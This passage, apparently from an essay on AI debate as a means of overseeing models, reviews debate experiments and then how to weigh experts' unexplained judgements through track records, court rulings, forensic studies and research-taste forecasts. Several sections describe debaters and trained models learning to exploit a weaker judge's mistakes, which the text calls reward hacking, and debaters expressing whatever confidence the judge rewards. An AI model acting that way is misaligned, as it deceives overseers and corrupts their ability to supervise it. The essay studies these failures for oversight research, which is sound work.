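Several non-experts might judge more reliably than one. Carro and colleagues tested this by taking people who had read the same debate and voted separately, then sorting them into groups of three and combining their votes. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it, the study's highest figure for human judges. With a simple majority vote, accuracy after the debate was 62.5 per cent, only two fewer correct groups out of 72.

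Condorcet's jury theorem predicts roughly this result. If three people judge independently and each has a 59 per cent chance of being right, their majority will be right about 63 per cent of the time. The theorem also explains why voting helped less in groups where most members began with the false belief. Even with weighted votes, these groups were right only 44 per cent of the time after the debate. Letting people discuss their answers did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent.

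Carro and colleagues also set up panels of AI judges, instructing some to hold the true general belief and others the false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate often switched to the majority's answer during discussion. Those with the right answer abandoned it 25.8 per cent of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent. The correct minorities switched more often even though they had reported slightly higher confidence.

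This suggests that a correct expert in a group of similar judges may not win the others over. The evidence is weak, however. The difference in how often correct and incorrect minorities gave way was not significant once the researchers allowed for confidence. The models' "beliefs" also came from instructions, which some judges may have followed more firmly than others. In panels that mixed several models and gave them different personas, incorrect minorities gave way more often than correct ones. Discussion also raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent in mixed panels of seven, but the study didn't separate the effect of using different models from that of using different personas.

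### When the judge is a weaker model

Models would have to judge most debates in training, but the models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges gave mixed results. Five commercial models, given no instructions about what to believe, answered 85 to 93 per cent of questions correctly before the debate, which left little room for improvement. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a change just short of significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

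When the researchers told the five commercial models to hold true or false beliefs, each started with about half of its answers right. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent and GPT-4o's from 54 to 61, but the other three hardly changed. The researchers had told the judges to answer from an assigned point of view but to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that stuck to the false answer may just have been following the first instruction.

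*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its debates, one model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem and the proposed answer, judges whether the answer is correct. The researchers compared this with a version that had no critic, using five pairs of stronger and weaker models.

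Debate helped three of the five pairs and made no difference to the other two. The measure was macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for recognising correct answers and the other for recognising incorrect ones. It rose by 7 to 16 points in the three successful pairs, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. One of these gains shrank from 14 points to 7 when the judge had simpler instructions.

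In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also worked through the critic's objections. If the critic names an input on which a program fails, for example, the judge can trace the program on that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said without checking it. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts from one of these judges, they found signs of independent checking in 67 to 82 per cent of those reached without a critic and 16 to 31 per cent of those reached with one.

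The critic's opening statement accounted for almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that the result extends to tasks without clear answers.

A debate about a tacit judgement would meet the first condition if the honest debater is better than the judge at recognising a bad contact, but it would fail the second because the judge cannot work through the claim. The officer can only treat the claim as testimony, which is how the judges in the unsuccessful pairs treated objections they could have checked.

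### Training models to debate

Researchers did not train AI models to win debates in any of these experiments. However, debate is meant for training, and a debater that practises against a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to show that judges became more accurate when models trained by debating themselves. An earlier attempt found no significant improvement.

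*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) compared two ways of training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. In both, the rewards came from a judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained further. In the ordinary version, the model only had to satisfy the judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. When the researchers added a critic, the judge stayed reliable throughout training.

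Debate led to a higher peak accuracy, recovering 45 per cent of the performance gap, which is usually the difference in performance between training with a weak supervisor and training with correct answers. But the critic can learn to exploit the judge, and Kenton and colleagues warn that this is likely unless developers constrain the players. Carro and colleagues describe another experiment on mathematical reasoning in which accuracy rose but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

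The research team's summary of the study presents debate as a possible way to supervise "fuzzy" tasks. In mathematics, however, somebody can check the decisive step, and a critic who finds a false line can point to it. Guan and Hou also used verifiable tasks in *When Debate Fails*, where they trained agents to play the prover-estimator game.

### Two games of chess

An informal project called *Deception Chess* seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing tacit judgement. A player faces a chess computer, advised by three stronger players, one honest and two who secretly want the player to lose. Chess suits this test because strong players judge many positions by feel, and people can later use a chess engine to check who was right.

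In the first game, the player won but thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. When the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move, one of the liars also thought it was the best move, but invented a worry that the queen would get trapped. The player chose something safer. A chess engine later showed that the queen could have been trapped, so the lie had saved the player from a possible disaster. Near the end, the honest adviser recommended a sacrifice that he believed would lead to a won endgame, but the player found it suspicious and turned it down.

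The player said he had judged the moves rather than the advisers, and that recognising a good move was much easier than finding one. However, he was not far below the advisers in skill, and the computer played badly. The liars had also given good advice for much of the game to build trust.

The gap in skill was wider in the second game. The player was new to chess, and the advisers could rarely discuss a line with him beyond the next move or two, so they had to argue from general strategic principles. This made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions. With time running out, the player made a capture that the honest adviser had called a horrible blunder, and lost the game.

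The organiser ran only these two games and didn't compare them with games by a player who had no advisers. Chess notation confused the second player, who was also short of time. The games don't isolate tacit judgement either, because an adviser with more time could have defended many of the disputed moves by showing what would happen next.

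## When does an expert's unexplained judgement deserve belief?

The beginner in the second chess game could not follow his advisers' reasons, but he might have learned something from how often each had been right before. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the beginner's situation the novice/2-expert problem, in which two experts disagree and someone who can't become an expert in time has to decide which one to believe. Goldman's novice has no opinion on the subject, or none that he would rely on. The funding officer is worse off, because the officer leans towards the wrong answer before asking anyone.

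### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman lists five things a novice could use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments lose most of their value when the novice can't follow the reasons. They usually contain what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only insiders can assess. A novice can still judge by how the exchange goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a polished speaker or a well-coached witness can give the same impression. This method doesn't work when an expert says only "that looks like a bad contact", because there are no points to rebut. It is also least reliable in AI debate, because training rewards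 debaters for seeming to have an answer to everything.

Comparing experts' interests helps a judge decide whom to believe when only one of them has a reason to mislead. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may also prefer to fund studies of their more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap. Two AI debaters have equal and opposite interests by design, so comparing their interests can't show which one to believe, though it may help a judge decide which outside expert to consult.

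Agreement from other experts can still support an unexplained judgement. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's devoted followers fail this condition because they believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. An expert who ran a separate experiment would meet it, as would one who heard the first expert's reasons, looked hard for flaws and would have reported any.

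Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that judging a view by how many people hold it is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general. It could fail, for example, when the novice doesn't know how reliable the guru is. In that case, a follower who is good at choosing gurus and picked this one over several others gives the novice some evidence of the guru's reliability. If the novice already knows how often the guru is right, the follower's agreement adds no evidence.

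Credentials can also still count as evidence when an expert gives no explanation, but that evidence is second-hand. Goldman treats a degree or a high reputation as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that someone has mastered what they consider fundamental. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested how well reputation predicts accuracy. They ran six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. The participants briefly described their experience, rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do, and then estimated five to ten facts that the researchers already knew.

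The experts agreed closely about who was best. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, even in workshops where most had just met. But these ratings barely predicted accuracy. In the first round of answers, the correlation between status and accuracy ranged from -0.22 to 0.39, and none was statistically significant. Each workshop had at most 25 people, and a group of 20 needs a correlation of about 0.44 to reach significance, so the study can't rule out a modest link. Still, it suggests that an expert's standing is poor evidence when nobody has checked the expert's answers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, see a similar danger in identifying experts by how they reason, since an astrologer can reason coherently without predicting anything.

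Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. Judging one seems to require the expertise that the novice lacks, because someone has to know which of the expert's past answers were right. Goldman answers that a statement only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check at another. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. People who know nothing about cars can likewise see whether a mechanic's repair worked. A novice who has verified a few experts in this way can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

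Goldman admits that this often won't help in practice. A juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate how often each witness has been right.

### When intuition becomes reliable

If nobody has kept a record, a judge can at least ask whether the expert had a chance to acquire the skill. Kahneman and Klein (2009) address this question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions seemed very good. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but they mostly agreed.

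The psychologist Herbert Simon described intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer. If he is right, an expert's intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The expert doesn't have to be able to name the cues.

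Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions, because the babies' infections had real early signs and the nurses soon found out whether each suspicion was right. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

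A stock trader meets neither condition well. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so there is little for a trader to learn. People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself, which would have made his record of predictions look excellent.

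*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) explained that researchers had reached such different conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of the review, the experts who did well were livestock, soil and grain judges, astronomers, chess players, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, test pilots, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they were good at some of their tasks and not at others.

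Experts tended to do well when they judged things rather than people's behaviour, when those things stayed the same during the judgement, and when the task recurred and gave feedback. They also did better on problems they could break into parts. But debate is suited to those problems too, so a judge is likely to need unexplained expertise most on questions that are hard to break down, where experts are less dependable. The overlap is only partial, because the nurses' skill was real before anyone had broken it into parts.

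By these standards, an experimenter's ability to spot bad contacts is plausibly a real skill. Contacts fail in a limited number of ways, and an experimenter who suspects a bad one can redo it and see within a day whether the odd feature disappears. An engineer who thinks a design will become unmanageable gets slower and less clear feedback, because other people may have rewritten the program before the prediction can be checked. If the expert is an AI debater, the judge would want to know whether its training data included the cause eventually found for each curve, or only what people said when they saw the curve.

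These conditions are only grounds for expecting skill, since someone can practise for years in a regular environment and remain mediocre. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. That may hold for forecasting politics or share prices, but as a general claim it is hard to reconcile with the nurses or with half of Shanteau's list.

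### Why confidence is a poor guide

Experts may not be able to tell when their own intuitions are sound, so a judge may not be able to rely on their confidence. Kahneman experienced this in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After interviewing each candidate, he felt strongly that he could predict how they would perform. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless as predictions, but he noticed that the feeling remained just as strong.

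Kahneman and Klein explain that an intuition based on long experience and one based on a crude mental shortcut both come to mind as a single answer, with no sign of where it came from. People feel confident if their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy or repeats itself. An expert with three reports that all trace back to one mistaken measurement may feel surer than an expert with two good measurements that differ slightly.

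Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and face consequences for their mistakes, often refuse to give opinions outside their own area. Their confidence may well be informative. But a judge would first have to know that the expert works under those conditions, and a debater trained to persuade can express whatever level of confidence the judge is likely to reward.

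### Turning a judgement into a hit rate

When the judge can't check an expert's claim that "this looks wrong", they can use the expert's track record instead. Anyone who can count the past cases can check how often the expert was right when saying this. The figures in this part are invented.

Suppose the judge gives the counterintuitive answer a prior of 10 per cent. On many similar questions, an outside expert whose pay does not depend on the verdict has backed the counterintuitive answer in 80 per cent of the cases where it was true and 20 per cent of those where it was false. In 1,000 such cases, the expert would back the counterintuitive answer in 80 of the 100 where it is true and 180 of the 900 where it is false. So when the expert backs it, it is true in 80 cases out of 260, or about 31 per cent.

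The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9. If a second expert with the same record agrees, and their mistakes are independent of the first expert's, the odds rise by another factor of 4.

| What the judge learns | Odds on the counterintuitive answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One expert backs it | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| A second expert, who always copies the first, backs it too | 4 to 9 | 31% |
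| A second expert, who copies the first half of the time, backs it too | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| A second, independent expert backs it too | 16 to 9 | 64% |

The fourth row shows how quickly the value of a second opinion falls. The second expert agrees with the first 90 per cent of the time when the first is right and 60 per cent of the time when the first is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Copies of one AI model, or specialists who trained in the same laboratory, may be closer to this row than to the last.

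The judge needs to know separately how often the expert backs the counterintuitive answer when it is true and when it is false, because overall accuracy can be misleading. In the 1,000 cases, the expert is right in 80 of the 100 where the counterintuitive answer is true and 720 of the 900 where it is false, which is 80 per cent overall. Someone who always gives the plausible answer is right 90 per cent of the time but gives the judge no information. An experienced sceptic with a 90 per cent record could be useless on the questions where the judge needs help.

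One such expert would not change the verdict either, because 31 per cent is less than half. Two independent experts could help if the judge chose the counterintuitive answer only when both backed it. The judge would then get 64 of the 100 counterintuitive truths right and 36 of the 900 ordinary ones wrong, so accuracy would rise from 90 to 92.8 per cent.

The funding officer has an easier case. The officer began with a 30 per cent probability that the dip was an artefact, and the judgement of one experimenter with this record would raise it to 63 per cent, so the honest debater would win without explaining anything about silver paint.

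An expert's track record supports belief only if it covers verdicts the expert gave freely. A debater's own track record doesn't help, because the debater now has to defend its assigned answer whatever it sees.

Establishing a good record also takes many cases. If only one question in ten has a counterintuitive answer, a file of 100 past questions contains about ten of them. An expert who got eight of those ten right could have a true rate between about 44 and 97 per cent. The problem gets worse as the prior falls. At a prior of 1 per cent, an expert who recognises 80 per cent of the counterintuitive truths can tip the verdict only if they wrongly back fewer than about 0.8 per cent of the falsehoods. Even if the expert had never made that mistake, it would take about 370 cases to be 95 per cent sure that the rate was that low.

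### The expert who examined a tyre

In the United States, a trial judge can prevent a jury from hearing an expert who relies on experience. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to make sure that scientific testimony is reliable. Judges could ask whether anyone had tested the theory, whether it had been peer reviewed, how often it led to errors and whether other scientists accepted it. Lower courts then disagreed about whether this applied to experts who claimed skill and experience rather than a scientific theory.

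The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on this kind of judgement in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999). A tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan had blown out, killing one passenger and injuring others, and the family sued the manufacturer. Their expert, Dennis Carlson, examined the tyre by sight and touch for four signs that a driver had run it underinflated or overloaded. If he found fewer than two, and no other obvious cause, he concluded that the tyre was defective.

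The tyre was about five years old, bald in places and badly repaired after at least two punctures. Carlson admitted that the tyre showed all four signs to a limited degree, but judged none of them significant. The trial judge excluded his testimony. An appeal court reversed that decision because it thought the reliability test covered only science, but the Supreme Court sided with the trial judge.

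The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of every kind of expert testimony. It saw no clear line between scientific and other specialised knowledge. Judges could use the four questions from *Daubert* where those questions made sense, including for experts who rely on experience. The court required an expert to use in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that an expert in the field uses at work.

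That standard alone would be too weak for a debate because it compares experts with their own profession, so a careful astrologer could meet it. The court recognised that general acceptance does not show reliability in a discipline such as astrology. In an earlier case, which the National Research Council's *The Age of Expert Testimony* (2002) discusses alongside *Kumho*, the court had said that judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own say-so.

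*Kumho* doesn't forbid tacit judgement. Carlson's problem was that he had a rule but no evidence that it worked. The court found no sign that other tyre experts used his method or drew such fine distinctions, and no published work that validated his method. But a ruling on admissibility decides only whether jurors may hear a witness. They still have to decide how much to believe, and a judge who applies a flexible test can admit a lot of testimony from experts whose accuracy hasn't been measured.

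### Matching cartridge cases

Forensic examiners often make judgements of this kind. A firearms examiner compares the marks on two spent cartridge cases under a microscope and decides whether the same gun fired both. The profession's standard is "sufficient agreement" between the marks, and each examiner learns from training and experience how much is sufficient.

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), concluded that years of experience, certification and good professional practice can't replace evidence of accuracy. It said that subjective methods, which rely on the examiner's judgement, must be tested in black-box studies. In these studies, researchers who know the right answers give many examiners many samples and count the mistakes, without needing to know how the examiners reached their conclusions.

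PCAST found only one well-designed study of this type for firearms, in which researchers at the Ames Laboratory sent cartridge cases to 218 examiners. Each examiner made 15 comparisons, five between cases fired by the same gun and ten between cases fired by different guns.

| Examiner's answer | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 22 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 |
| Different guns | 4 | 1,421 |
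| Total | 1,090 | 2,178 |

Examiners wrongly matched 22 of 2,178 pairs, or 1.0 per cent, if inconclusive answers count as responses but not as errors. PCAST excluded inconclusive answers, which gives 22 of 1,443, or 1.5 per cent. It judged that one study, not yet published in a peer-reviewed journal, was not enough to establish that the method was valid.

Critics objected from both sides. In a 2021 statement, the US Department of Justice rejected the claim that only black-box studies can show that a subjective method is valid. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich, in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science* (2020), argued that the published error rates were too low because an inconclusive answer can be a mistake. If all 735 inconclusive answers counted as errors, examiners would have been wrong about 35 per cent of the pairs from different guns.

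A juror who uses likelihood ratios can avoid part of this dispute. Examiners answered "same gun" for 98.6 per cent of the pairs from one gun and 1.0 per cent of the pairs from different guns, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of about 98. They answered "inconclusive" for 1.0 per cent of the pairs from one gun and 33.7 per cent of the pairs from different guns. An inconclusive answer was therefore about 33 times more probable in this study when the guns were different, and a defendant could cite it as evidence of innocence.

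Examiners also vary widely around this average. Five of the 218 made 20 of the 22 false matches. Those five had only 50 comparisons of different guns between them, so they were wrong in 40 per cent of them, and "same gun" from one of these examiners would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Picking them out afterwards exaggerates the contrast, since some of their mistakes may have been bad luck. Still, a court hears one examiner, and it can learn little from the profession's average about whether that examiner resembles the five or the other 213.

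Maria Cuellar and colleagues reviewed the later studies in *Methodological problems in every black-box study of forensic firearm comparisons* (2024) and concluded that the error rates remain unknown. For example, examiners had volunteered, and many had not returned all their answers. If weaker examiners were less likely to volunteer or to finish, the studies make examiners look more accurate than they are. Better-run studies could correct these faults. Researchers can fire the guns themselves, so they know the right answers.

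### When the right answer is itself in dispute

In 1969, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were heavy aluminium bars that would ring very slightly when a wave passed. Heat makes a bar vibrate too, so Weber looked for simultaneous peaks in two bars about 1,000 kilometres apart. He reported more of these than chance would produce. Theorists objected that waves strong enough for him to detect would mean the galaxy was losing mass implausibly fast. Other groups built bars and found nothing.

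Harry Collins interviewed the physicists involved and described the dispute in *Changing Order* (1985). Building a sensitive detector takes tacit skill, so a failure to find waves might mean that there are none or that the builders lacked the skill. A detector is good if it gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and finding that out requires a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

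The problem doesn't arise when everyone agrees on what success looks like. The laboratories that tried to copy a laser knew they had succeeded when the beam could vaporise concrete. Without such a test, the physicists judged each other's work partly by the experimenter's personality, the prestige of the university and even nationality. Similar credentials predicted little in Burgman and colleagues' workshops.

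Weber's critics tried to settle the dispute by calibration. They fed pulses of known energy into a bar and checked whether the equipment detected them. Their data processing, which used both the size and the timing of the vibrations, found the pulses much more easily than Weber's, which followed only changes in energy. Weber accepted this but replied that real waves might have a different form from the pulses, and that his method found more events in the real data. Collins concluded that calibration assumes the substitute signal is similar to the unknown one, so it can't settle a dispute when scientists doubt that similarity. In his account, no single experimental argument was decisive, and physicists stopped taking Weber seriously only after one critic's forceful campaign.

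Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). He agreed that calibration is not infallible and that it did not settle this case alone. But the critics had also analysed their own data with Weber's preferred method and still found nothing. They had discovered that an error in one of Weber's programs had created most of the coincidences on one tape. Weber had also reported coincidences between his detector and another group's without noticing that the two recordings used different time standards, so the events he had called simultaneous were more than four hours apart. Franklin concluded that physicists rejected the claim for good reasons, which they had weighed together.

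Franklin seems to be right about Weber. The argument about the clocks is especially strong because people can follow it without a feel for aluminium bars. In Goldman's terms it is exoteric, and a judge in a debate could understand it as easily as the version number in the dispute about code. In 2015, detectors far more sensitive than Weber's registered gravitational waves for the first time, and the signals were much too weak for his bars to detect.

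Collins's problem would remain even if Weber had labelled the tapes correctly and made no programming errors. The honest debater would then have only the calibration and the other groups' failures as evidence, and its opponent could reply that the calibration used the wrong type of pulse and that the other groups lacked skill.

The regress can undermine a track record without anyone noticing. To score the experimenter who recognises bad contacts, someone has to know which old curves came from bad contacts. If a technician redid each contact and recorded whether the dip disappeared, the officer can compare the expert's judgements with those results. If other experimenters sorted the curves by looking at them, the score measures only how well the expert agrees with colleagues, who might all share the same mistake. Records of research taste are especially vulnerable, because the researchers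 who decide which ideas succeeded often share the taste being tested.

### Does the record cover this case?

Suppose the officer finds an experimenter with a track record of judgements that were checked by redoing the contacts. The honest debater's opponent can accept every figure in that record and still deny that it applies to this film. It can argue that most of the earlier samples were ordinary metals, which don't change state at 40 kelvin, while this film is a new material, and new materials sometimes do change state.

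The objection can reverse the verdict. Suppose that, in new materials, the experimenter still recognises 80 per cent of bad contacts but also mistakes half of the real changes of state for bad contacts. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to 1.6, which lowers the officer's probability that the dip is an artefact from 63 to 41 per cent.

Carlson lost on a similar point. The Supreme Court asked whether he could tell what had caused this particular worn and punctured tyre to fail, not whether inspecting tyres by sight and touch is reliable in general. Weber, in his reply about the pulses, also claimed that a record on one class of signals did not carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein consider such limits normal. They call expertise "fractionated" because a professional who is skilled at one task often has no skill at a neighbouring one, and neither the professional nor an observer can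 easily see where the skill ends. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but unable to judge whether its shares are cheap.

But the opponent can always find a difference between this case and the past ones, because no two cases are identical. If the officer accepts every such objection, the relevant class shrinks from all thin films to new materials, then to new materials with silver paint contacts, and soon contains no past cases. The honest debater can answer an objection if the record includes enough past cases that share the difference. If 40 of the earlier films were new materials and the experimenter did just as well on those, the officer can ignore the objection. If only three were new materials, the officer has to decide whether the difference matters, and that may take the same kind of experience as reading the curve.

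Debate also changes which cases come up. The experimenter's track record comes from whatever the laboratory happened to measure, but a trained dishonest debater will look for questions that experts like this one get wrong. The two rates would be useful in a debate only if they came from cases that debaters had chosen to dispute, and if someone had established the right answers to those cases without relying on the debate.

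## How well does taste in research predict what turns out right?

A laboratory can test how well an experimenter spots bad contacts by redoing the contacts. Research taste is harder to test because the claim that an idea is worth a year's work can be right in different ways: other experts may agree with it, the idea may do well by the field's own standards (usually publication and citations), or the idea may be true or work when somebody tries it. A judge in a debate wants to know whether the idea is true or will work, but most of the evidence about taste concerns agreement and success within the field.

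### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees to see whether they would reach the same decisions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014, or 26 per cent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent, in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large.

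If the 2021 committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35 per cent of all papers. The reviewers' judgement removed about a third of that disagreement. This slightly overstates their consistency, because the 882 papers include 118 that were withdrawn by their authors after the first reviews and counted as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27 per cent.

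The committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. A committee accepted 49 per cent of the papers that the other accepted and 15 per cent of the rest. One acceptance is therefore evidence that a second committee would accept the same paper, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.3.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. They could recommend their favourite papers for a talk. Of the papers in the experiment, one set of committees chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three in common. For another 24 papers, the members of each committee were unanimous but the two committees reached opposite decisions, so anyone who consulted just one of them would have seen an expert consensus.

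Hurried reviewing doesn't explain all of this. In a survey at the same conference, people who had written several papers together disagreed roughly a third of the time on which of those papers was better.

### Do highly rated papers do better?

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the reviewers' scores had predicted citations. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. They also traced 680 of the rejected papers, for which the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at recognising weak papers but poor at recognising strong ones. One rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

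The result for accepted papers is weaker evidence against reviewers' judgment than it seems. These papers had all scored well, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken any correlation. The main score was also meant to measure quality, not influence. But reviewers had answered a separate question about likely impact, and those answers had a correlation of only 0.16 with citations. Reviewers' confidence in their reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also earns citations.

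They also warn that "Consistency does not imply correctness." Two committees that both chose the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and learn nothing about quality. They add that if reviewers are bound to make some mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that no type of paper is always rejected.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train AI models in scientific taste, which they define as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other, and trained a model to identify the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised its accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. It did about as well on papers from 2025, which were published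 after those in its training pairs. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6 per cent without such training.

These figures do not show that the models have better taste than the NeurIPS reviewers. The reviewers were scoring papers that mostly fell close together, while the models compared papers with very different citation counts. The task also doesn't require the more cited paper to be right, so a false result that hundreds of people cite to refute it would count as a good choice. In one example, the model's reasoning covers how recent the papers are, how general their topics are and whether citations will build momentum, all of which would help predict attention.

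Tong and colleagues defend their definition by citing David Hume, who thought the joint verdict of qualified judges could set a standard of taste. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate model on each researcher's ratings of ideas instead of using a shared standard. Such a model might help the researcher sort proposals, but in a debate its output would be evidence only of what that person likes.

### Guessing results before they are known

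Predictions of experimental results are easier to score, because the experiment gives an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Psychologists and economists have scored predictions about replications, in which a new team repeats a published study to see whether it gets the same result. *Predicting Replicability* (2021), by Michael Gordon and colleagues, pooled forecasts for 103 findings, about half of which replicated. Betting among researchers correctly predicted the outcome for about 73 per cent of the findings, and surveys of researchers did so for about 71 per cent.

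People with no training in the field can also predict replication to some extent. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), gave 233 laypeople plain descriptions of 27 studies. They were right 59 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent when they were also told how strong the original statistical evidence was. The comparison with experts is rough because the two projects used different sets of studies. Still, it seems a debater could state much of what the experts knew here, such as how surprising a claim is and how much data supported it.

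Neuroscientists did less well than language models on BrainBench, a test described in *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results* (Luo et al., 2024). Each question shows two versions of a real study's abstract, the original and one with the findings changed but still coherent. The 171 experts picked the original 63 per cent of the time, and the models averaged 81 per cent. The models gave no reasons, because each answer was simply the version with the more predictable text. The researchers checked for signs that the models had memorised the originals and found none, but some of the models' advantage could come from traces that the editing left in the wording.

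The closest test of research taste comes from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs in their own area, and their majority vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It scored 64.4 per cent.

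The specialists agreed with their group's majority 75.1 per cent of the time, but each specialist's own vote counted towards that majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69 per cent of the time. The specialists therefore agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, and the views they shared did not help them predict correctly.

The comparison between the experts and the model is less certain. On 45 pairs, the model got 29 right and the experts got 22, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for each. Wen and colleagues also picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the results, and those five scored 60 per cent. The experts worked from summaries and spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, whereas a researcher choosing a project might think about it for weeks.

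There is firmer evidence that models can learn to predict which of two research ideas will work better. On all 1,585 test pairs, the trained model scored 77 per cent and the untrained one about 52 per cent. Each pair came from a single paper, and authors usually report that their new method did better, so a model could score well just by picking the newer idea. However, the trained model was about as accurate when the older idea had done better. It also scored 63.6 per cent on unpublished projects that it could not have read about.

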